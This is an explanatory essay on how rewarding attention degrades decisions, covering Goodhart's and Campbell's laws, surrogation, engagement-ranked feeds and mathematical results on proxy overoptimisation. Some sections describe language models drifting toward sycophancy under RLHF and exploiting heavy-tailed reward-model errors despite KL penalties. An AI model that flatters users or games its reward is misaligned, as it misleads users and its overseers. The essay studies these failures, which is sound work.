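# Rewarding attention: what engagement incentives do to the quality of decisions

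## Attention as a reward and how decisions are judged

An engagement incentive rewards a person, an organisation or a computer system for the attention it wins. Television programmes depend on their ratings to stay on air, and social media companies rank posts by the clicks and replies they expect each post to get. In many such settings, it matters more whether a claim is true or a piece of advice is sound. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied how rewarding attention affects judgement, largely in separate literatures.

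Suppose a public-health adviser puts the chance that local hospitals will run out of beds this winter at one in five. A television producer chooses among several experts to fill a slot every evening. The adviser has noticed that the producer calls after she says something alarming and stops calling after she says something measured. Nobody has asked her to exaggerate, and she may think that a larger audience lets her do more good. But her airtime depends on how striking her warnings are, so she has an incentive to make a one-in-five chance sound more likely than it is.

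The *target* is what matters in a task. For the adviser, it is a warning that matches the danger, so that hospitals and households prepare in proportion. A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in for the target that brings the agent some benefit, in her case airtime. *Attention* is the time and notice that an audience gives to a person, a message or a product. Because attention is mostly mental, companies instead record *engagement*, which is behaviour they take as a sign of attention, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies, shares and return visits. *Approval* is a positive rating from an audience or a user, such as five stars or a thumbs-up.

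Engagement, attention, approval and good advice often occur separately. A viewer who writes an adviser a furious reply has engaged with her but does not approve of her. A television playing in an empty kitchen adds to viewing time even though nobody is paying attention. A patient may give top marks to a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold, although they do nothing for it. A correct but dull warning ("the risk is small, but order the extra beds now") may get neither clicks nor praise. Evidence about one kind of reward therefore does not necessarily apply to another. A system that maximises replies can benefit from quarrels, whereas one that maximises approval is more likely to flatter people.

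### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known statement of the problem with proxies comes from British monetary policy. In the late 1960s the Bank of England asked the economist Charles Goodhart to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would hold. His estimates suggested a fairly stable relation. The Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, since a stable relation would let it limit the growth of money through interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 lending and money grew far faster than his equation predicted, and the equation broke down, as Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, "within a couple of years of being estimated".

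Goodhart also noticed that when such equations failed in other countries, the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its main indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he put this into what he calls a "jocular footnote". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which a pattern found in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The case that gave rise to the law has rival explanations. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates, while his critics said that policy had been too loose.

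The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. The word "target" can mislead here, because Strathern uses it for a number that people have to hit. In the terms above, that number is the proxy reward, and what matters is what it fails to capture.

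Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, arrived at much the same idea in the same period, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has the better claim to priority. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned their fees from pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to its questions. Another case was the police "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

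Under his law, the adviser's airtime becomes a worse guide to how useful she is, and her advice gets worse. The *Goodhart effect* is the weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and its target once someone or something optimises the proxy. *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the target starts to fall. Optimisation may do good up to that point. An adviser chasing airtime might first drop her jargon and only later exaggerate the danger.

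### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The adviser may exaggerate to please the producer, knowing that a full diary of interviews is no evidence of good advice, or she may have come to think that the interviews show how good her advice is. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this confusion *surrogation*, in which managers act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. A manager whose job is to keep customers happy, for example, starts to treat the score on the satisfaction survey as satisfaction. Their two experiments varied how pay depended on measures of a strategy. Surrogation was most common when pay depended on a single measure and less common when it depended on several. *Surrogation*, a seminar page of ERIM, the Erasmus research institute for management in Rotterdam, summarises a later study which found that the presence of a measure was enough to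 cause surrogation, even with no pay attached, and that keeping measure and goal apart takes more mental effort than confusing them.

The Goodhart effect does not require such confusion, because it concerns the relation between proxy and target, not anyone's beliefs. Real cases can be hard to classify. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent while the bank was pursuing "cross-selling", the sale of several products to each customer. Harris and Tayler, in a Harvard Business Review article reprinted by the NZ Herald, present this as a company losing sight of its strategy by focusing on a metric. *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply in MIT Sloan Management Review, calls it a plain instance of Goodhart's law and blames the executives who set the target, not measurement itself. Both could be right about different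 people. Staff who opened accounts that nobody had asked for can hardly have believed they were building relationships with customers, but managers who read the totals may well have believed it.

The difference matters for remedies because changing the reward should lead an adviser who is only playing along with it to give more sober advice, but may not change the behavior of one who has surrogated. Experiments on business strategy do not establish how often experienced professionals surrogate when lives are at stake.

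Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a related process in which the measure comes to determine what people want as well as what they believe. He gives the example of a couple on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. His other examples include likes and retweets on Twitter.

### One mechanism, or a family resemblance?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, explains all this. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid a cent for every rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. The account has four parts: a regulator (the officials), a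 goal (fewer rats), agents whom the regulator rewards or selects (the catchers), and a proxy on which the reward depends (the tails).

On this account, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when success on it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do nothing for the goal. When rat tails earn a reward, killing a rat raises the proxy and serves the goal. Sealing a sewer would serve the goal but earn nothing, and breeding rats earns money while harming the goal. Effort therefore drifts towards whatever produces tails with the least work, even if nobody cheats. John and colleagues apply the scheme to the brain, where they treat dopamine as a proxy for the value of an action. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, and the brain strengthens the connections that led to the drug, without any intent to game the signal. They also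 apply the scheme to social media, where the "agents" are the videos, which spread or vanish according to clicks and viewing time.

They do not claim that every proxy fails. A regulator that faces competition of its own may have to correct a bad measure, and some signals are too hard to fake. They also concede that their link between complexity and failure has not yet been rigorously tested. One might add that a table of proxy failures, however long, cannot show how often proxies work well enough.

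In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises a more philosophical doubt. He agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what. In his view, saying that a metric distorts our values explains little, because a proxy leaves things out by definition. This is also what makes it useful, since it lets people decide when the true value is too complicated to measure. He instead uses a mathematical model to study when maximising a proxy leads to worse outcomes. His answer concerns the long run, so a proxy could still improve outcomes for a while.

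### Why attention makes a tempting reward

John and colleagues give three general reasons why regulators fall back on proxies, which can help explain why the producer does not reward good advice directly, even if she wants it on the air. Regulators often cannot observe the goal, they cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and they need to rank the options on one scale to choose consistently. Attention works fairly well as a proxy under all three limitations. A website logs clicks as a by-product of serving pages, so the measure costs almost nothing, and it is available as a number within minutes.

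The target is often measured late or not at all. Hospital figures for the winter, for example, are available only after it ends. Worse, if the adviser's warning leads hospitals to add beds and they then cope, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, and she may look like an alarmist.

Many companies also sell attention. Advertisers pay a broadcaster for viewers, whether or not the programme has informed them correctly. Viewing time is therefore close to the broadcaster's commercial target itself, and is only a proxy for the public, who need the warning to be right. A company may have no commercial reason to fix a measure that serves the public badly.

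### Feeds and language models

*Engagement-based ranking* orders content by the engagement that a model expects it to produce. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to *X exposes algorithm secrets*, a report in the online advertising trade publication PPC Land. X says the system gathers candidate posts from accounts that the user follows and from the rest of the network. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen reactions. Likes, replies and reposts count as positive, while blocks, mutes and reports count as negative, so the designers allow for some engagement that signals dislike. However, people also reply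 when they are angry, and the system still counts those replies as positive.

The weights a feed gives to likes, replies and retweets strongly affect which posts rank highest. In documentation that Twitter released in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, if we take the file at face value, as NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* does. Suppose a measured warning has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. It scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.185. An alarming warning with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.36, about seven times as high, although it is only a fifth as likely to be liked. X has since replaced that system, but a weighted sum still works this way.

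Some economists would object that clicks and replies reveal what people want. John and colleagues discuss an extreme form of this view, Becker and Murphy's 1988 argument that an addict's drug-taking by definition reflects the addict's preferences, and answer that it rules out proxy failure by assumption. One way to test the objection is to ask people for their *stated preferences*, what they say they want, which may differ from what their behaviour suggests. The objection has little force for the adviser's forecast, because the number of free beds does not depend on what viewers enjoy.

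Language models are trained with a related reward. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet a usable assistant. In the standard procedure, developers then show human raters pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters would probably pick. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds of generated answers to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The proxy here is the reward model's estimate of human approval. Approval should follow accuracy fairly closely when raters can check an answer, but a confident or agreeable mistake may win when they can't. *Sycophancy* is a model's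 tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Neth counts it as a proxy failure of RLHF, in which models drift toward sycophancy because users like it.

### Good decisions and lucky ones

Claiming that a reward makes decisions worse requires a way to judge decisions. *Decision quality* is how good a choice or judgement is given what the person could have known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Suppose a health authority can buy a fully effective vaccine for 10 million pounds, and an outbreak without it would cost 200 million. If the chance of an outbreak is 10%, going without the vaccine costs 20 million on average, so buying it is the better decision, even though nine times out of ten no outbreak comes and the purchase looks like waste.

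That average, called the *expected loss*, is one measure of decision quality. Accuracy, the share of judgements that are right, is another. Experiments on news often use a variant called *truth discernment*, the number of true items a person judges true minus the number of false items they judge true. If there are as many true items as false ones, someone who believes everything scores zero. Forecasts can also be judged on *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

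The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on a probability forecast. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original version also counts the error on the event's not happening, so its values are twice as large.) If the true chance that hospitals overflow is 20% and the adviser says so, her average score will be

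0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

If she says 90% to attract attention, her average score will be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. Her honest forecast of 20% gives the best average score, so a forecaster whose reward depended on this score would have no reason to exaggerate. In one winter out of five, however, the hospitals do overflow, and the exaggerator scores a near-perfect 0.01 and seems to have foreseen the crisis. Researchers therefore need a great many forecasts to tell whether sought-after pundits forecast worse than obscure ones.

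A *high-stakes setting* is one where errors are seriously harmful or hard to reverse, often with late or unclear feedback. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, and the viewer finds out that same night. A wrong decision on hospital capacity can lead to deaths before anyone recognises the mistake. "High stakes" can also refer to what the agent personally stands to gain or lose on the proxy, such as a job or a bonus. John and colleagues use it this way, and report the common view that higher stakes of this kind make the proxy diverge further from the goal. A chess streamer may have only this second kind of stakes, depending on clicks for a living but harming nobody, while the adviser has both.

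Results from low-stakes settings may mislead in either direction when applied to high-stakes decisions. People may take more care when an error could kill, and hospitals and ministries have reviews and legal duties that a social media feed lacks. On the other hand, mistakes may be harder to notice. One natural safeguard is to stop pursuing a proxy once outcomes get worse, but Neth points out that this works only if somebody can tell that they are getting worse, which is difficult when the effects come late. A pandemic adviser may see one or two pandemics in a career, far too few for a Brier score to separate skill from luck, but she will have the viewing figures for each interview the next morning.

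## What mathematics says about optimising a proxy

Suppose the television producer scores each expert by audience size and invites back only those above a cut-off. As she raises the cut-off, optimising the proxy harder, the average quality of the advice may keep rising, level off, or fall. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out conditions for each outcome. These mostly concern how the score differs from the quality of the advice, which the producer may know little about.

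### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the target. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the size of an expert's audience depends partly on how useful her advice was and partly on luck, such as a slow news day, the experts with the largest audiences will tend to be both useful and lucky. Their advice is probably good, but not as good as one would infer from audience size alone. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

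*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the link between the proxy and the goal. Among ordinary health reports, the livelier ones may also be clearer, so that more useful reports get more clicks. But the most-clicked reports may be about miracle cures. Sometimes the link fails because the rule used to describe it was always too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that curves outside the observed range. In other cases, a different process takes over past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for.

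In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that does not improve the target. Useful advice may attract many comments because viewers have questions about it, but a programme that ends every item with "Do you agree?" will get more comments without giving better advice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training against it will produce longer answers that are no better.

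*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs only when other people have their own aims. Once experts know how the producer chooses among them, some will pick fights on air or pay for followers. Campbell's law and bounties like the one on rats' tails in Hanoi are also in this category.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The second objection is partly justified, because ordinary noise makes a proxy disappointing but not harmful.

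### Ordinary noise

Write the score as

M = G + noise

where M is the measure, G is the target, and the noise is everything else that moves the score. Count all three from their averages, so that zero means an average expert. Suppose that G and the noise both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other.

For normal variables, the expected target at a given score lies on a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Independent noise adds nothing to that covariance, which is therefore just var(G). It does add to the variance of M. The result is

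E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

If the noise has three times the variance of the target, the slope is a quarter. An expert who scores 4 points above average is on average 1 point better than her colleagues, and one who scores 8 points above average is on average 2 points better. Harder selection still helps, but the expected gain on the target is only a quarter of the gain in score. The producer can lower her expectations to match, but she has no reason to change her choice, since the highest scorer still has the highest expected value on the target.

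An expert with a high score may be a good bet and still turn out to be worse than average. With var(G) = 1, this is true of about one in eight experts who score 4. A streaming service can tolerate that rate across thousands of film recommendations, but a ministry that appoints one adviser for a pandemic makes only one choice.

The score also becomes less informative among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that in this normal case the correlation between M and G within the top-scoring group shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, though extremely slowly. The top scorers are better than the rest, but their order mostly reflects luck.

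### Heavy tails

Everything so far assumed a bell curve, under which extreme luck almost never happens. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is a standard example, and height is a standard counterexample. If two people's heights add up to an extraordinary total, both people are probably tall, but if their fortunes do, one of them is probably a billionaire and the other may have any amount of money.

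The same reasoning applies to a score. When the noise has a heavy tail and the target does not, an extremely high score is almost always due to extremely large noise, and the target could have any value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate this for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential noise, which is on the border between light-tailed and heavy-tailed, the average target rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off. With power-law noise, where the probability of a value shrinks as a fixed power of its size, the average target rises, peaks, and then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection.

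The fall can begin early. Their rule of thumb for such noise is that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and target, can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would be remarkable for any measure of advice, yet the rule's limit would then be about the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and picking the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes that the target is bounded. When the target also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the target has the heavier tail, the measure keeps getting better towards the top. In one of their examples where the noise had the heavier tail, the fall began only at around the top one in four million.

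The theorem applies only if the noise is heavy-tailed on a scale where it is also independent of the target. A heavy tail in view counts, where a few videos get millions of views and most get hardly any, is not enough to show this. Suppose quality and luck multiply, so that the number of views is e raised to the power of (G + noise), with both terms normal. View counts then have a heavy tail, but ranking videos by views gives the same order as ranking them by the logarithm of views. On that scale the noise is normal, and harder selection keeps helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback loops could produce noise that meets the theorem's condition, for instance when a recommender changes the tastes that it then measures, but they do not measure such noise in attention data.

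### Why independent noise does no lasting harm

Even the heavy-tailed result only brings the target back to its baseline, and the target cannot fall below that while the noise is independent, whatever the shape of the tail. A better expert needs less luck than a worse one to clear the cut-off, so she is at least as likely to clear it. The experts above any cut-off are therefore at least as good, on average, as the whole pool. A producer who sets the cut-off on such a score far too high does no worse, on average, than by choosing at random. But she misses the gain that a more moderate cut-off would have brought, and that a better method of choosing might have brought.

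Optimising a proxy can do worse than choosing at random only if the noise in the proxy depends on the target, or if raising the score uses up something needed for the target. Such dependence is easy to imagine when the proxy is attention, because fear and novelty attract viewers, and an author can make a false claim as frightening or novel as they like.

In the normal model, a covariance c between target and noise changes the slope to

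(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(noise) + 2c)

The slope is negative when c is below −var(G). With var(G) = 1, var(noise) = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and the expert who scores 4 is on average 1 point worse than her colleagues. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse this model and conclude that the target still rises without limit, and that dependence therefore does not change the nature of the effect. But they assume that the target varies more than the noise. This rules out a negative slope, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in absolute value. Attention data may well break that assumption, since programmes can differ far more in how exciting they are than in how sound they are. However, because the relation is a straight line, a proxy that does harm at the top also does harm in the middle, so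 a modest sample of past cases would reveal the harm.

When the noise in a proxy is heavy-tailed, selecting harder on the proxy can make the target worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the target is never negative and averages 1, and the noise tends to be larger where the target is smaller. As the cut-off on the proxy rises, the average target among the cases above it falls towards zero. It falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, because in this construction a lighter tail links extreme noise more closely to a low target. Doubling the cut-off divides the average target by about 4 when the tail exponent is 3, and by about 16 when it is 5.

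El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a still worse case, in which the average target falls without limit. The noise has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the target, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. Only the thickness of the noise's tail differs, and it is thickest where the target is worst.

Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example that one might read as a story about virality. The target is normal with variance 1. Middling items, those within one unit of average, receive normal noise with variance 4, and all others receive none. Extremely high scores then belong almost entirely to lucky middling items, and the average target among them approaches 1, whereas independent noise of this kind would let it grow for ever. (The paper puts the limit at 0, which overlooks that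 the better middling items still clear a high bar more easily.)

A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such dependence might arise in a feed. A recommender adjusts what it shows according to a user's replies, while the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers test 100,000 versions of the recommender on a model of the user that is accurate except that it treats tastes as ten times more stable than they are. Test scores and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, about 61,000, has a true score of 986, while the highest true score available is above 56,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as only suggestive.

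### Shared budgets

So far, the producer has only chosen among experts as they are. An expert who wants to be chosen can also change what she does, but her time on air is limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of trade-off. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that all draw on a limited resource, and gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them.

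Suppose a broadcast has two features, accuracy and arousal (how much it stirs people up), and its value is their sum. Arousal counts towards the value because people ignore dull warnings. A little arousal, from a vivid opening sentence for example, displaces almost no accuracy, but each further unit displaces more than the last. For a given level of arousal, the highest accuracy available is 10 − (arousal)²/10. The proxy rewards arousal alone.

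| Arousal | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

Negative accuracy means that a broadcast misleads people more than silence would. The reward improves the broadcast until arousal reaches 5. Past that point the gain shrinks, and it is gone by 10. Beyond 10, the reward does real damage. This happens without any noise or any mistake about how arousal works.

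Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of such a proxy converges, it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. They also show that the total loss can be arbitrarily large under three conditions. The person must want more of every feature. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which typically happens when each extra unit of a feature brings less benefit or is harder to produce. At least one omitted feature must also be able to get very bad. A film service can do little damage however hard it optimises, but bad advice about an epidemic can do much more.

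The paper's example is a content feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity, and community well-being. The shared resource represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. When the proxy contains any two of the four features, total value eventually drops below its starting point. Finite attention is a realistic assumption, since a minute spent on one post is not available for another. It is less clear that real companies push a fixed proxy to its limit. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, was favourable but included a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

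The paper also offers two remedies. If the machine can hold the omitted features constant, gains on the proxy are real gains. People can also keep replacing the proxy with one built from whatever features matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often people update the proxy. Feeds may fail the second condition because evidence about a community's well-being may take years to arrive.

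A related result applies when attention is a means to another goal. An adviser, for example, may build an audience so that people will listen when an epidemic comes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that receives a large reward for reaching its final goal and must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. An intermediate state is useful only as a way to reach the goal. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the final reward for each step spent in the intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there permanently. By the same logic, an adviser rewarded every day for her followers would keep gathering them and never sacrifice popularity to give an unwelcome warning. The result requires the final goal to be a rare event, as emergencies are.

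Economists reached a similar conclusion about human effort much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides her effort between tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. In the simplest case, there are two tasks, only one of them is measurable, and she finds an hour on either equally burdensome. A bonus for the measurable task then draws all her effort to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, as long as the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström gave the example of teachers who spend too little time on creativity because their pay depends on test scores.

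The adviser fits this model fairly well, because an hour she spends in the studio is one she can't spend on the hospital data. She fits it less well if the two tasks help each other, as when viewers' questions show her what she has overlooked, or if she cares enough about being right to do the checking anyway.

### Can any proxy be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show that a proxy is rarely both simple enough to measure and impossible to game. They call a proxy and a target *hackable* if switching from one policy, or way of behaving, to another can raise the proxy while lowering the target.

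Suppose a channel has three formats: a briefing worth 10 to the public, a debate worth 6 and a shouting match worth 0. Their audience scores are 10, 9 and 0. The scores and values rank the formats in the same order, so a channel that must stick to one format never loses public value by choosing a higher-scoring one. It can lose value if it is allowed to mix formats. A schedule of 80% briefings and 20% shouting matches averages 8 in both value and score. Switching to debates all week raises the score to 9 but lowers the value to 6. Only a debate score of exactly 6 would rule out every such switch.

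Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose among all policies, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the target does or gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not change this. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A feed that can adjust the mix of millions of posts is close to the unrestricted case, while an editor choosing among a few approved formats is close to the finite one.

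This result concerns what can be guaranteed. The authors call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because an optimiser may never come across a change that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition should start from reasonable proxies and count a fall in the true reward as hacking only if it goes below some threshold.

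*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies how often optimising a proxy leads to a policy that does worse on the target. It uses small simulated worlds and explains the results geometrically. Each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a region with many flat sides. The target and the proxy are directions in that region.

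A walker crossing a field has a target due east but follows a proxy that points 60 degrees north of east. Each step along the proxy also takes the walker some way east. Then the walker meets a fence that runs from south-east to north-west. To keep gaining on the proxy, the walker has to follow the fence north-west, and every step now leads further from the target. The proxy's error was the same throughout, but it did no harm until the walker met a constraint. A smaller angle between proxy and target makes such a turn less likely.

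Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, using proxies that blended the target with a second, random reward. In 19.3% of the tests, optimising the proxy first raised the target reward and then lowered it. The figure does not apply to newsrooms or social media, where the gap between attention and accuracy is not random, but it suggests that the pattern is neither universal nor rare.

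The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose you know that the target's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step less than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction must also help the target, but a step further away might not. You therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the field, where θ is 60°, that limit is 87% of the maximum. Walking along the fence raises the proxy at only 26% of the maximum rate, so you stop when you reach the fence.

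The rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it stops as soon as the score on any target within the angle might fall. The authors recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential, as it is in many high-stakes decisions. But it gives no protection if θ is set too low. Experts could judge a sample of outcomes to estimate the angle, but this is hardest when outcomes are rare and come late.

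### Penalties for drifting

Developers of language models use a softer safeguard, penalising the model for moving too far from its starting version. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each possible answer's new probability to its old one, averaged using the new probabilities. They hope that a model that stays close to its old behaviour will keep giving answers that the reward model can score reliably.

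Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising a model for diverging from its original behaviour can fail completely when the error in the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Raising the share of answers with rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, while leaving the rest in their old proportions, increases the average reward by at least 10 or so and produces about 0.15 units of divergence. Raising the share with rewards above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with only about 0.0003 units. With a high enough threshold, the model can achieve any gain in average reward for almost no penalty. If the extreme rewards are errors, its answers are no better on average than before. With an exponential tail, the same gain would require about 10 units of divergence however high the threshold.

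Similarly, a broadcaster told to keep its output close to last year's could comply by repeating almost the whole schedule and adding one spectacular hoax.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, by contrast, relaxing the penalty improves the target without limit, provided the target has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two open reward models seemed mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 units of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible sequence, and they doubt that the errors are independent, since language models do overoptimise in training experiments. Their theorem shows that the bad policies exist and score well, but it does not show that training will find them.

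A reward taken directly from audience numbers could have a heavier tail than a reward model's score. Capping it, or using its logarithm, would remove the tail and so prevent this particular failure. Kwa and colleagues warn that this has a drawback when the true stakes are also heavy-tailed. Capped rewards give a trading program no incentive to avoid enormous losses. An adviser's value may likewise lie mainly in the one warning of her career that averts a disaster, and a capped score would reward that warning no more than any other good interview.

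## Models in which the proxy is attention

The theorems show when optimising a proxy does harm, but they don't explain why attention would be such a proxy. Four models offer explanations, and in three of them nobody tries to mislead anyone.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell whether the guest loves the chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

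In their model, a user scrolls through posts or videos one at a time, and two "selves" share control of her. The reflective self looks ahead, and its preferences count as what she really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
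- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide to leave.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second she would rather leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook her. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average (possibly none), and each costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

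expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items, which are worth 2.5 to her in total. When p is 0.5, she overstays by one item on average, so the session lasts six items and leaves her 1.5 better off than if she had never opened the app. When p is 0.8, she overstays by four items on average, so the session lasts nine items and leaves her 1.5 worse off.

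But she might not open it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self decides whether to visit and knows how visits turn out on average. With these numbers, she breaks even at a p of about 0.71, where a session lasts 7.5 items, and beyond that she stays away. A platform that keeps making its content harder to put down would see sessions lengthen steadily until its users suddenly quit. The 9-item session can happen only if something bypasses her decision to visit, such as a video a friend embedded in a message.

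Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so the last column of this table uses v = 1.5 + p, which makes v rise with p.

| p | Session length | Net utility if v stays at 1.5 | Net utility if v = 1.5 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −6.5 | −2.0 |

The platform observes only session length, which is the same in both cases. In the last column, optimising for session length helps the user until p reaches about 0.55 and then harms her, which is overoptimisation. In the second-to-last column, every increase harms her.

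Session length is still a good proxy if nothing on the platform is very hard to put down and all items are about equally valuable, because longer sessions then mostly mean that people want more. If every item is worth 1.5 and p never exceeds 0.05, choosing the content that gives the longest sessions leaves the user at most 0.08 worse off. When items differ in value, the proxy can fail even without an impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold people longer than one short video that answers their question.

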